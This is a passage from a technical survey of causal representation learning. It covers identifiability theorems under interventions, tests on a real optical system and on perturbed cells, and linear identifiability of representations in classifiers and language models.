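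Causal representation learning aims to recover such factors together with the graph of causes among them. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, take this definition from a 2021 paper by Schölkopf and colleagues. The graph has an arrow from each factor to every factor it directly affects, and following the arrows never leads back to the start. Here the graph is D → L, and D is called a parent of L. A factor's ancestors are its parents, their parents, and so on. Each factor has a mechanism that sets its value from its parents and its own noise, so the joint density splits into one term per mechanism:

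p(D, L) = p(D) p(L | D).

Even someone who can see the factors may be unable to tell from ordinary samples which factor causes which. A model in which the lamp controls the daylight, with D = −L/2 plus noise, produces the same joint distribution as the true model. If the factors are hidden, the analyst has to resolve this ambiguity as well as those of unmixing.

### What an intervention can change

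An intervention changes the mechanism of one factor and leaves the others alone. The table shows four ways to intervene on the lamp.

| Kind of intervention | New mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | L = −0.5D + ε_L | A less sensitive sensor |
| Soft, noise only | L = −D + 2ε_L | A less accurate sensor |
| Perfect | L = ε_L | A person who sets the lamp at random |
| Do-intervention | L = 1 | A lamp stuck at one brightness |

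A perfect intervention cuts a factor off from its parents, while a soft one only changes how the factor depends on them. A do-intervention is a perfect intervention that also removes the factor's randomness. The analyst typically has one collection of photographs from normal operation and another from after the intervention. The photographs are not paired, and the analyst does not need to be told which factor the intervention changed.

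Whether the second collection rules out the rival description, with coordinates T = L + D and D, depends on the type of intervention. If a person sets the lamp at random, the total becomes T = D + ε_L. Under the rival description, this intervention would have to add an arrow from D to T, but perfect interventions only remove arrows. An analyst who knows that the intervention was perfect can therefore reject the rival description. But if the sensor only becomes less accurate, the total becomes 2ε_L, which is still independent of the daylight, and the rival description fits both collections as well as the true one.

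Intervening on the daylight alone does not rule out the rival either, because reducing the daylight's variance leaves T and D independent. Squires and colleagues prove that for linear models, one intervention per factor is necessary in the worst case.

### A proof using inverse covariances

Squires and colleagues also prove that one perfect intervention per factor is enough if both the mixing and the causal model are linear. Their proof relies on comparing inverse covariance matrices. The lamp example illustrates this. Suppose two light meters give the readings X₁ = 2D + L and X₂ = D + 2L, and the analyst sees only these readings.

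Each mechanism states that some combination of the factors equals noise with variance 1. Here the combinations are D = ε_D and L + D = ε_L. In terms of the readings, D = (2X₁ − X₂)/3 and L + D = (X₁ + X₂)/3. Write a = (2, −1)/3 and b = (1, 1)/3 for the two sets of coefficients. The inverse covariance matrix of the readings is then

Θ₀ = aaᵀ + bbᵀ.

In general there is one such term for each factor i, built from a vector rᵢ that describes its mechanism. An intervention on factor i replaces rᵢ with some rᵢ′. All the other terms cancel when we subtract the old matrix from the new one:

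Θ_new − Θ₀ = rᵢ′rᵢ′ᵀ − rᵢrᵢᵀ.

If the factor has no parents, its mechanism involves only the factor itself before and after the intervention. The two vectors are then multiples of each other, and the difference has rank one. If the factor has parents, the two vectors generally point in different directions, and the difference has rank two. The analyst can therefore proceed as follows:

1. In one collection, half-closed blinds have reduced the variance of the daylight to ¼. The difference from normal operation is 3aaᵀ = ⅓[4, −2; −2, 1]. It has rank one and its columns are proportional to (2, −1), so 2X₁ − X₂ is a factor without parents, up to scale.
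2. In another collection, a person has set the lamp at random. The lamp's vector changes from b to c = (−1, 2)/3, since L = (2X₂ − X₁)/3. The difference is ccᵀ − bbᵀ = ⅓[0, −1; −1, 1], which has rank two, so this intervention changed a factor that has a parent.
3. In normal operation, 2X₁ − X₂ has variance 9, which fixes the size of the daylight's term aaᵀ. Subtracting that term from the matrix for the second intervention leaves ccᵀ, so the other factor is 2X₂ − X₁, up to scale.
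4. Subtracting the same term from Θ₀ leaves bbᵀ, so X₁ + X₂ is pure noise in normal operation. Since X₁ + X₂ is the sum of the two recovered factors, the second factor equals minus the first plus noise.

The analyst has now found both factors, which one causes the other, and how strong the effect is. With more factors, the algorithm starts with those that have no parents. It then removes the directions it has found and looks for interventions that leave only one new dimension. An intervention does this once the algorithm has found all the parents of the factor it targets. A standard matrix factorisation replaces the subtractions in steps 3 and 4.

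The same calculation shows why soft interventions are weaker. With the less sensitive sensor, step 2 still gives a matrix of rank two, but step 3 returns L + 0.5D instead of L. The analyst cannot detect this, because L + 0.5D depends on the daylight in normal operation and is independent of it afterwards, as if the intervention had been perfect. With the less accurate sensor, the difference has rank one, and L + D looks like a factor without parents. The theorem for soft interventions therefore excludes those that change only the noise. Under the theorem's conditions, the analyst can recover which factors are ancestors of which, but each factor may remain mixed with its ancestors.

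### Nonlinear mixing

Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, allow the mixing function to be a polynomial and make no assumption about the graph. They first prove that if a polynomial decoder reconstructs the data perfectly, the learned factors match the true ones up to a linear map and a shift. In the simplest case, a single factor z produces three observed values, each a quadratic in z. The decoder must reproduce these values as quadratics in the learned factor ẑ, so both ẑ and ẑ² are polynomials in z of degree at most two. If ẑ contained z², then ẑ² would have degree four, so ẑ must be linear in z.

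A do-intervention then separates the factors. In photographs where the lamp is fixed at one brightness, the learner searches for a combination of coordinates that stays constant. Any combination that included the daylight would vary, so the constant one must be the lamp's brightness, up to shift and scale. In tests with one do-intervention per factor and polynomial mixing, the MCC was between 0.95 and 1.00, even when the factors had many causal links.

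For other smooth mixing functions, the guarantee is approximate, and it requires many do-interventions on each factor because a set of images with the lamp fixed at one brightness gives no information about other brightnesses. Ahuja and colleagues tested this on images of two balls whose coordinates were the factors. With one do-intervention per coordinate, the MCC was between 0.33 and 0.43, depending on how they generated the positions. With nine, it was between 0.81 and 0.88.

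They also found a replacement for independence that needs no interventions. If the mixing is polynomial and each factor's range is bounded, the factors can be identified as long as every pair of factor values can occur together, however rarely. For height and foot size, this means that some tall people must have small feet, even if very few do. The MCC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for uniform factors, which meet this condition, and between 0.59 and 0.73 for causally linked factors that do not.

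Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, restrict the causal model instead. The factors must be Gaussian and affect one another linearly, but the mixing can be any smooth function that gives different outputs for different factors. Their proof uses the log-odds that an observation came from one collection and not another. As in time-contrastive learning, the unknown stretching caused by the mixing function cancels. If the intervention does not shift the mean, what remains is

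−½ zᵀ(Λ_new − Λ₀)z + a constant,

where z contains the factors behind the observation and Λ is their inverse covariance matrix. For the half-closed blinds this is −1.5D² plus a constant, so photographs with equal log-odds have equal amounts of daylight above or below the average. The matrix again has rank one or two. Working through the graph from its parentless factors, Buchholz and colleagues show that the shapes of such surfaces determine the mixing function up to a linear map, and the linear proof does the rest.

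They constructed counterexamples to test their assumptions. If every intervention on a factor with parents changes only its noise, any causal graph is compatible with the data. The result also fails if the noise can have any distribution. One do-intervention per factor is not enough with unrestricted mixing, which fits the poor results Ahuja's team got with a single do-intervention on images.

In their own experiments, a neural network trained to distinguish the collections recovered the factors with an MCC between 0.93 and 0.99 on artificial data and between 0.87 and 0.94 on images of balls. These interventions all shifted a factor's mean. In a simpler test with linear mixing and no shifts, the same method scored 0.05, while a version with a linear encoder scored 0.90. The theorem covers interventions with and without shifts, but without a shift, training often failed to find the best solution.

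von Kügelgen and colleagues restrict neither the mixing function nor the mechanisms beyond smoothness and invertibility. For two factors, they need data from normal operation and one perfect intervention on each factor, provided the mechanisms before and after are not fine-tuned to each other. For any number of factors, they need two different perfect interventions on each. The factors are then determined up to order and a separate stretching of each. All the remaining solutions also agree about how strongly the factors influence one another, so an analyst can draw causal conclusions without resolving the ambiguity.

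According to Ng and colleagues, theorems based on pairs of interventions assume that the analyst knows which data sets share a target. Ng and colleagues prove that for interventions on single factors, this knowledge amounts to knowing the targets, up to the order of the factors. The requirement is hard to meet, because someone who has not yet found the factors will rarely know that two experiments changed the same one.

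### Soft interventions on several factors

Perfect interventions on single factors are rare outside a laboratory. Techniques such as RNA interference are soft interventions because they reduce a gene's activity without removing other influences on it. A drug may affect several processes at once.

*Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2023) keeps the mixing linear but lets the factors affect one another nonlinearly. Its method uses the score, the gradient of the log-density. An intervention on the lamp changes only the term log p(L | D), so in the true coordinates, only the score entries for the lamp and its parent can change. In wrong coordinates, the change usually spreads over more entries. The method looks for the linear map that makes the scores vary least between environments (data sets collected under different conditions).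 *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (2024) also covers general mixing functions.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, drop the requirement that each intervention affects only one factor. For linear models, they recover the whole graph, but a factor may remain mixed with its "surrounding" parents, the parents it shares with all its children. Suppose the lamp attracts moths, whose number depends on the lamp's brightness but not directly on the daylight. The daylight then does not surround the lamp, and replacing L with L + D would require a new arrow from the daylight to the moths. If the moths also respond directly to the daylight, the replacement leaves every arrow in place, so the lamp may remain mixed with the daylight. Jin and Syrgkanis show that this ambiguity is essentially unavoidable in their setting.

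Ng and colleagues show that the factors can be identified up to the same ambiguity with unrestricted smooth mixing, provided the mechanisms are nonlinear with additive Gaussian noise or belong to a related class. They use third derivatives of the log-density because second derivatives are symmetric and cannot determine the direction of every arrow. Their assumptions require many environments. Two factors joined by one arrow need eight sufficiently different ones, whereas the proof for the lamp used three data sets.

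The table compares the main theorems. "Any" mixing still has to be smooth and invertible.

| Theorem | Mixing | Causal model | Data required | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One perfect intervention per factor | Order and scale |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One soft intervention per factor | Mixing with ancestors |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | Any | One do-intervention per factor | Order, shift and scale |
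| Buchholz and colleagues | Any | Linear, Gaussian | One perfect intervention per factor | Order and scale |
| Varici and colleagues | Linear | Many nonlinear models | Perfect interventions on single factors | Order and scale |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any | Any | Two perfect interventions per factor | Order and separate stretching |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | Linear | Linear | Varied environments, soft interventions allowed | Mixing with surrounding parents |
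| Ng and colleagues | Any | Nonlinear, Gaussian noise | Many varied environments, soft interventions allowed | Mixing with surrounding parents |

Some results cover only part of the problem. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) gives conditions for recovering the graph from at most one intervention per factor, without assuming linearity, Gaussian noise or a known number of factors. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) recovers the factors from do-interventions on several of them at once, but only if the mixing is linear.

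### Pairs and sparse mechanisms

A counterfactual pair shows the same situation with and without an intervention. For the lamp, it might be two photographs taken under the same clouds, one with the sensor in control and one with a person in control. Brehmer and colleagues proved in 2022 that such pairs identify the factors up to order and a separate stretching of each, for any smooth invertible mixing and a general causal graph. In their summary of the result, Ahuja and colleagues list one condition on the mechanisms, that each factor must be an invertible function of its own noise.

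These pairs differ from those Ada-GVAE uses, in which the unselected factors stay the same. If the blinds close, the lamp responds, so both factors change between the photographs even though the intervention affected only one mechanism. If a person adjusts the lamp, only the lamp changes. The pattern of changes therefore contains information about the arrows. However, such pairs are hard to obtain. For example, sequencing a cell's RNA normally destroys the cell, so biologists cannot measure the same cell with and without a drug.

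Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) showed that unpaired data can be enough if each intervention changes only a few factors, even if nobody knows which ones. Lopez, Tagasovska and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling*, describe their method as an iVAE with a learned on–off switch for every combination of intervention and factor. Training penalises the switches that are on.

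This assumption can determine the rotation that an iVAE cannot identify when only the means of Gaussian factors change. Suppose one intervention moves the first factor by 3 and another moves the second by 3. After a rotation by 45 degrees, each intervention moves both coordinates by about 2.1. The rotated model needs four switches instead of two, so the penalty rules it out. The argument fails if every intervention affects every factor, because then the true model has no advantage.

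### Theorems from 2026

*TRACE* (Fan, Zhang and Cheng, 2026) models mechanisms in time series that change gradually, whereas earlier work assumed that they switch abruptly from one state to another. When a car enters a bend, for instance, the relation between steering and sideways acceleration changes gradually. The paper models each intermediate mechanism as a weighted average of a few basic ones and proves that both the factors and the changing weights are identifiable. In experiments, the recovered weights had a correlation of up to 0.99 with the true ones. But training still requires labelled recordings of every basic mechanism in its pure form, so the theorem does not remove the need for side information.

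Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models*, use no interventions and do not require an invertible mixing function. They take two groups of measurements, A and B, that are related only through hidden factors, and compute the second derivatives of the log-density with respect to one measurement from each group. The matrix of these derivatives equals

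V_A Cov(Z | A, B) V_Bᵀ,

where Z contains the hidden factors that link the groups, and V_A and V_B describe how the measurements respond to them. Its rank is the number of those factors, unless some of them leave no trace in one of the groups. The formula requires the derivative of log p(A | Z) with respect to A to be linear in Z, apart from a constant, and likewise for B. Some nonlinear measurements meet this condition exactly, such as X = exp(Z + ε) with Gaussian noise, and others meet it approximately if there is little noise.

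If each measurement depends on a single hidden factor, the test can show how many factors there are, which measurements belong to each, and part of the graph. It cannot always determine the direction of an arrow. For example, data from normal operation alone could link the lamp to the daylight without showing which controls the other. The test also doesn't recover the factors' values in each observation, only how the factors are arranged.

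### A test on a real optical system

Researchers usually test these methods on artificial data that meet the methods' assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, instead used a light tunnel. This is a closed chamber with a coloured light source, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and several sensors. A computer sets the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters, so the true values of these five factors are known for every image.

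The physics is simple. Pixel values grow roughly in proportion to the light settings until the camera is overexposed, and the filters dim the light by an amount that depends on the angle between them. Reflections from the filter frames reveal the individual angles. A network trained with labels recovered all five factors reliably, so the images contain enough information to identify them. Since a program generated the causal links between the factors, the experiment mainly tests assumptions about the mixing.

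Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families. Buchholz's team had proposed the contrastive method. The multiview method compares different sets of measurements and should recover the factors they share. CITRIS uses time series and information about which factor each intervention changed. For comparison, the researchers also ran every method on the output of a noise-free simulator of the tunnel.

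| Method | Score | Simulated data | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | MCC | 0.891 | 0.285 |
| Multiview, light colours | Recovered? | Yes | Yes |
| Multiview, filter angles | Recovered? | No | No |
| CITRIS | R² with the matching factor | 0.120 | 0.092 |

The contrastive method worked on simulated images but failed on real ones, where its five runs also returned very different causal graphs. Gamella and colleagues attribute this to noise. The light source flickers, the camera adds errors, and the strength of both depends on the positions of the filters. The theorem covers noise that is added to the image and independent of the factors, but not noise of this kind. The explanation is plausible because noise is the main difference between the two data sets, though the simulated images come from a small neural network and may differ from the real ones in other ways.

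The other failures also occurred on the simulated data, so noise cannot explain them. The multiview method failed to find the filter angles even when one of its two views was a sensor that measured the angle almost perfectly. The sensor network learned to pass on the angle, but the image network did not learn to extract it, although the same architecture could do so when trained with labels. It is unclear why CITRIS failed. The researchers left out a step of the original procedure that selects models using the true factors, because a real user would not have them.

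The researchers searched widely over settings, reproduced earlier results on artificial data and consulted the inventors of the contrastive and multiview methods, so a simple programming error is unlikely to explain the failures. They could not rule out unsuitable architectures or too little data as causes for the multiview method and CITRIS. Tests on one system cannot establish how a whole family of methods performs, but a general method that fails on five factors in a controlled chamber is unlikely to do better on a complicated scene.

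### Perturbed cells

Biology offers many real interventions. Researchers can disable a gene or add a chemical and then measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. Squires and colleagues analysed 90,000 lung cancer cells carrying 83 different mutations of the gene KRAS, and treated each mutation as an intervention on one hidden factor. In the learned graph, several mutations at positions known to drive cancer acted on factors with many descendants. Five of the factors were associated with survival among 589 patients, at a lenient significance level of 0.1 after correction for multiple testing. Squires and colleagues call the output exploratory.

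Sample size is one reason for caution. The method recovered the known answer on data simulated with parameters estimated from these cells, but those tests used between one million and 100 million samples, and the real data set is much smaller. It is also uncertain whether each mutation changes a single mechanism, as the method assumes, and the result can't be checked against the true factors because nobody knows them.

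Lopez and colleagues assumed only that each perturbation affects a few biological processes. They adapted the sparse method to the noise in single-cell measurements and applied it to two large collections of genetic perturbations. Models that used the sparsity assumption did better than the alternatives on a transfer-learning task, which tests how well a trained model extends to new perturbations. This is useful evidence for sparsity as an inductive bias, but weaker evidence that the learned coordinates match real processes, because a model could predict new perturbations well while mixing several processes in one coordinate.

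## What is reproducible inside networks trained to predict

The methods described so far are designed to recover hidden factors, but most networks in use are trained to predict. A classifier predicts the label of an image, and a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Two such networks trained separately often end up with similar internal representations. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, explained why in an idealised case by proving a form of statistical, not structural, identifiability. They showed that if two models assign the same probabilities to every output, and the outputs are diverse enough, the models' last-layer representations agree up to an invertible linear map.

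### From equal probabilities to a linear map

The theorem covers models that compute a vector f(x) from the input, have a vector g(y) for each possible output, and turn the inner products into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

The inner product f(x)·g(y) is the logit of y. In a language model, x is the text so far, y is the next token, and f(x) is the representation just before the final linear layer. Image classifiers and the language models BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 compute logits this way.

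Suppose a second model, with vectors f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities. The sum in the denominator cancels in the ratio of two outputs' probabilities. Taking logarithms of that ratio in both models gives, for every input x and every pair of outputs a and b,

(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x).

If the representations have m entries, choose m pairs of outputs and make the difference vectors the columns of two matrices, L and L′. The equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If both matrices are invertible, then

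f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ f′(x).

The matrix (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ does not depend on x, so a single linear map connects the two representations for all inputs.

The diversity condition is that L and L′ are invertible, which requires at least m + 1 possible outputs. GPT-2 has enough outputs, with about 50,000 tokens and representations of roughly a thousand entries. The image classifier ResNet-50 has representations of 2,048 entries, so it cannot meet the condition when it predicts only the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Roeder and colleagues argue that randomly initialised networks with enough outputs will almost never violate the condition exactly. But, as with the time segments discussed earlier, the matrices could still be so close to singular that small errors in the probabilities become large errors in the map.

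### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a model has two inputs and three outputs. We multiply its representations by A = [1, 1; 0, 1] and its output vectors by the inverse transpose of A, [1, 0; −1, 1].

| | Original model | Transformed model |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of input 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Representation of input 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Output vector for "cat" | (2, 0) | (2, −2) |
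| Output vector for "dog" | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Output vector for "tree" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Logits for input 1 | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Logits for input 2 | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 0 |
| Cosine between the two representations | 0 | 0.71 |
| Cosine between "cat" and "dog" | 0 | −0.71 |

Both models give "cat" a probability of 79% for input 1 and "dog" a probability of 79% for input 2. No test of their predictions could distinguish them, but an analyst examining their neurons would describe them differently, because the first neuron responds only to input 1 in the original model and equally to both inputs in the transformed model. The cosine similarity also changes, as in the earlier experiment on handwritten digits, from 0 to 0.71. A different choice of A could bring it arbitrarily close to 1 or −1.

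Linear probes are less affected by the change. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a network's representation. A probe with weights w on the original model makes exactly the same predictions as one with weights A⁻ᵀw on the transformed model, so linear probes can predict the same properties from either model. However, the angles between probes can change. Two probes with perpendicular weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, −1) and (0, 1), whose cosine is −0.71. A claim that a network represents two concepts in orthogonal directions therefore needs evidence beyond the network's predictions. A probe's accuracy may also change in practice if its training penalises large weights, since the squared length of the first probe's weights has doubled.

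Training might not treat all linear maps alike. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes an argument by Kornblith and colleagues that measures of similarity should ignore rotations and reflections but not stretching, because the relative scale of activations matters for the task and because rotating a representation leaves the dynamics of gradient descent unchanged. Real training runs may therefore agree more closely than the theorem guarantees, but the extra agreement would come from training rather than from the predictions.

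### Properties shared by all equivalent language models

Without the diversity condition, part of the representation may have no effect on the predictions. If we add a third entry to every representation in the example and a matching zero to every output vector, that entry could contain the input's language, its length or random noise without changing the logits. A probe might then find the language in one model but not in another with identical predictions.

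*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) shows that two models give the same next-token probabilities if and only if an invertible linear map connects the parts of their representations that affect the logits, and a matching map connects the corresponding parts of their output vectors. The full representations can differ in dimension, but the parts that affect the logits must have the same dimension, which is therefore a property of the probabilities rather than of a particular network.

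They then ask which linear patterns found in one language model must occur in every equivalent one. One such pattern, relational linearity, involves a text s followed by a question q, such as "All roads lead to Rome" followed by "What is the written language?" A model has this property if the representation of the combined text equals a linear function of the representation of s alone, plus a shift, at least in the directions that decide between the relevant answers. If this holds within the part of the representation that affects the logits, either all equivalent models have the property or none do. The same is then true of a linear probe that predicts, from s alone, how the model would answer the question. The theorem does not establish that any model has the property.

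In another familiar pattern, the difference between the output vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that, within the part of the vector space that affects the model's predictions, this happens exactly when the log-odds of "easy" against "easiest" are the same multiple of the log-odds of "lucky" against "luckiest" in every context. Anyone can check this from the model's output probabilities, without looking inside the model. Outside that part of the space, the vectors could point anywhere.

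Yet researchers often see such parallels when they plot whole representations with PCA, which would mainly show the irrelevant directions if those varied a lot. Marconato and colleagues infer that these distortions are small in trained models. Either the diversity condition happens to hold, or the architecture and training favour some equivalent models over others.

Trained models are also unlikely to be exactly equivalent. They would need enough capacity to match the true distribution of text. The formula above gives every token a probability above zero, so they cannot match that distribution if some sequences never occur. The theorem also assumes that both models use the same set of tokens.

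### When the probabilities are only nearly equal

Roeder and colleagues tested how closely real networks match the linear prediction. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds directions in two representations whose values correlate as strongly as possible. The average correlation is 1 if one representation is an invertible linear function of the other. For networks trained to match patches of small photographs, the average rose with more training, more data, and wider hidden layers (from 64 to 8,192 units). They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found much higher correlations in the last layer than in three earlier ones. This agrees with the theory, although the theorem did not strictly apply because the four models differ in size and do not make identical predictions.

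Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that the difference between two models' predictions can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to aligning their representations. They measured this difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the extra expected training loss from using the second model to predict outputs drawn from the first.

The construction places the output vectors around a circle, with the inputs of each class clustered near the vector for that class. The second model has the same clusters in a different order around the circle. Both models assign the highest probability to the same class for every input but rank the other classes differently. Lengthening all the output vectors raises the probability of the top class in both models, and the other classes then hardly affect the divergence.

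| Length of output vectors | KL divergence | Mean correlation from CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The proof of linear identifiability shows why this can happen. It uses logarithms of probability ratios, which can be very sensitive to unlikely outputs. Suppose one model gives a picture of a cat a one-in-a-million chance of being a spaceship, and another gives it one in a billion. The difference adds only about 0.000006 to the divergence but changes the log-odds by 6.9. The same difficulty arises in language models, because only a few tokens are plausible in most contexts.

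Nielsen and colleagues saw similar reorderings when they trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean correlation was only 0.55. Their predictions also differed greatly, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so the experiment shows only that equally good models can have different representations. This is a weaker claim than the theorem's. Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes. In separate simulations, wider networks gave more similar predictions and more similar representations.

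A different measure of closeness between models does guarantee similar representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, 2026) use the root mean square difference between the two models' logits, after shifting each model's logits to average zero. They prove that the mean correlation from CCA falls short of 1 by at most a multiple of this distance squared. The guarantee is weak if the logits barely vary along one of the representation's dimensions, because the bound divides by that variance.

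The KL divergence limits the logit distance only if every probability is at least some positive number τ, with τ below ⅓:

(logit distance)² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × KL divergence.

With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front is at least 23 million. The dependence on τ is tight apart from logarithmic terms, so a better proof would not help much.

This matters for distillation, in which a small student network learns to copy a larger teacher. The standard method minimises the KL divergence between their predictions. In the 2026 experiments on images, students trained this way could match the teacher's predictions and still lose concepts that a linear probe could find in the teacher. Students trained to match the teacher's logits preserved more of those concepts. An engineer who has validated a probe on a teacher therefore cannot assume that a probe can find the same property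 in the student, however well the student performs.

### Earlier layers

The results above cover only the last layer, because they depend on a linear step from representation to logits. Nelson and colleagues extend them to layers that nonlinear steps connect to the output. Split a network into an encoder f, which runs up to the layer of interest, and the remaining layers g. Their Theorem 1 assumes that training fixes the network's final output and that g changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L in either direction. Representations from different runs then agree up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error of at most

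c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where c and Δ are constants that do not depend on the model.

For instance, the shear A from the two-dimensional example stretches some distances by a factor of 1.62 and shrinks others to 0.62 of their original length. If two networks have the same outputs but their representations differ by A, the later layers of at least one network must undo part of that distortion. The representations therefore can't differ by A if the later layers of both networks stretch or shrink distances by a factor of less than about 1.27, since 1.27 × 1.27 is less than 1.62.

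The square root makes the guarantee rather loose, since reducing the distortion from 4% to 1% only halves the permitted error. More basically, classifiers are supposed to discard information. Layers that give a thousand different pictures of cats almost the same output must shrink the distances between those pictures drastically, so L will be large. A small L is more plausible for an autoencoder, which has to reconstruct its input. Nelson and colleagues point out that several common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances. They also tested the predicted relation on small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, using activation functions that let them control the distortion. Agreement between runs improved as the distortion fell.

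### Removing the linear ambiguity

Theorem 2 of Nelson and colleagues applies ICA to representations that agree up to a linear map. Whitening the representations, which makes their coordinates uncorrelated with equal variance, reduces the unknown linear map to a rotation or reflection. ICA can then resolve everything except order and signs, as described earlier. This guarantee is also statistical rather than structural. If the original representations agree with an error of ε, the new ones agree with an error of at most Kε + K′ε², where the constants depend on the covariance of the representation and on the version of ICA.

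The researchers tested this in practice by aligning pairs of separately trained models. The table gives the average error left after alignment, as a fraction of the diameter of the representation space. Pythia-160M is a small language model, and a masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden patches of an image.

| Pair of models | Reordering only | ICA | Rigid map | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
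| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| ResNet-18 classifiers | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

The rigid and linear maps were the best available for each pair of models, and finding them requires running both models on the same inputs, which ICA does not require. ICA achieved 59% of the best rigid map's improvement over reordering for the masked autoencoders but only 25% for Pythia, so most of the rotation between the two language models remained.

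The best linear map between the language models left 60% of the error that remained after reordering alone, so Nelson and colleagues' description of the alignment as excellent seems generous. The masked autoencoders aligned much better, with only 18% of that error left. But Nelson and colleagues' theory predicts that masked autoencoders should agree up to a nearly rigid map, and allowing stretching as well cut the error by two-thirds, so much of the difference between those two runs was not a rotation. The absolute errors are hard to judge without knowing how well the same maps would align unrelated representations.

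ICA also helped in a practical test on OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. The task was to tell whether an experimenter had disabled a particular gene, using plates of cells that the classifier had not seen in training. The classifier was a set of decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time and so benefit from well-chosen coordinates. Averaged over six genes, the original representation scored 0.690, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whitening raised the score to 0.717, and ICA raised it further to 0.733. As a control, the whitened representation was randomly rotated, which keeps all the information and changes only the coordinates, and it scored 0.703. The experiment supports the claim that ICA partly separated biological effects from differences between plates, but the improvement was small.

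### When classifiers recover the true factors

If the true factors themselves define a model of the same form as the trained networks, runs that agree with each other also recover the true factors. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) give conditions under which this happens for a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting labels. They assume that the factors of each image form a vector z of length 1. Each class c has a central vector v_c, also of length 1, and the factors of its images have a density proportional to e^{κ v_c·z}, so they cluster around v_c equally in all directions. They also assume that different factors give different images.

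If all classes are equally common, the true log-odds between two classes for an image with factors z are

κ(v_c − v_c′)·z.

The unknown mixing function cancels, as it did in time-contrastive learning. A perfectly trained classifier has log-odds of (w_c − w_c′)·f(x), where f(x) is its representation and the vectors w_c are its output weights. Setting the two expressions equal gives the same equations as in the proof by Roeder and colleagues, with the true factors in place of the second model. If the class centres are numerous and spread out enough, the representation is a linear function of the true factors, but the individual factors remain mixed.

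In simulations with 100 classes and five factors, a linear map from the representation explained 99.8% of the variance in the true factors. This fell to 97.2% with ten factors and 82.1% with twenty. With five factors, it fell to 65.5% when the images were clustered more tightly around the class centres (raising κ from 10 to 50). All these cases met the theorem's assumptions about the data, so the failures must come from limited data or imperfect training. Replacing the assumed distribution with a Gaussian did no harm, and a Laplace distribution still gave 85.4%.

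Real labels fit the theorem's assumptions poorly. The theorem requires overlapping classes, so that an image with given factors could have come from any of several classes, but most photographs of cats clearly belong to one class. If every image has one certain label, a classifier that already labels them all correctly can keep lowering its loss by lengthening its output vectors, and it never reaches the minimum that the theorem assumes. Nielsen and colleagues raise this objection and prove that, for data with one label per input, two models can both come arbitrarily close to zero loss and still have representations that no linear map aligns. At most one of the two can therefore be close to linear in the true factors.

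The assumption of equal clustering in all directions is also doubtful here, as it is in contrastive learning, because a class of images will rarely vary equally in every factor. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that some factors do not fit on a sphere. The orientations of an object in space, for example, form a set with a different shape.

The theorem also requires the class labels to depend on every factor, and one of the paper's own tests does not meet this requirement. The researchers trained networks to classify the objects in the standard disentanglement data sets, then predicted other factors from the representation. In Shapes3D, the correlation between predicted and true object size was 0.99, compared with 0.21 for predictions from raw pixels. In the real images of MPI3D, the correlations for the two position factors were 0.83 and 0.71, compared with 0.14 and 0.44 from raw pixels.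 But the factors in these data sets are independent, so an object's category carries no information about its size or position. dSprites has only three shapes to predict, which could fix at most two dimensions of a 512-dimensional representation. The theorem therefore does not predict that these factors can be recovered. The networks probably kept the information because of their architecture and because nothing forced them to discard it.

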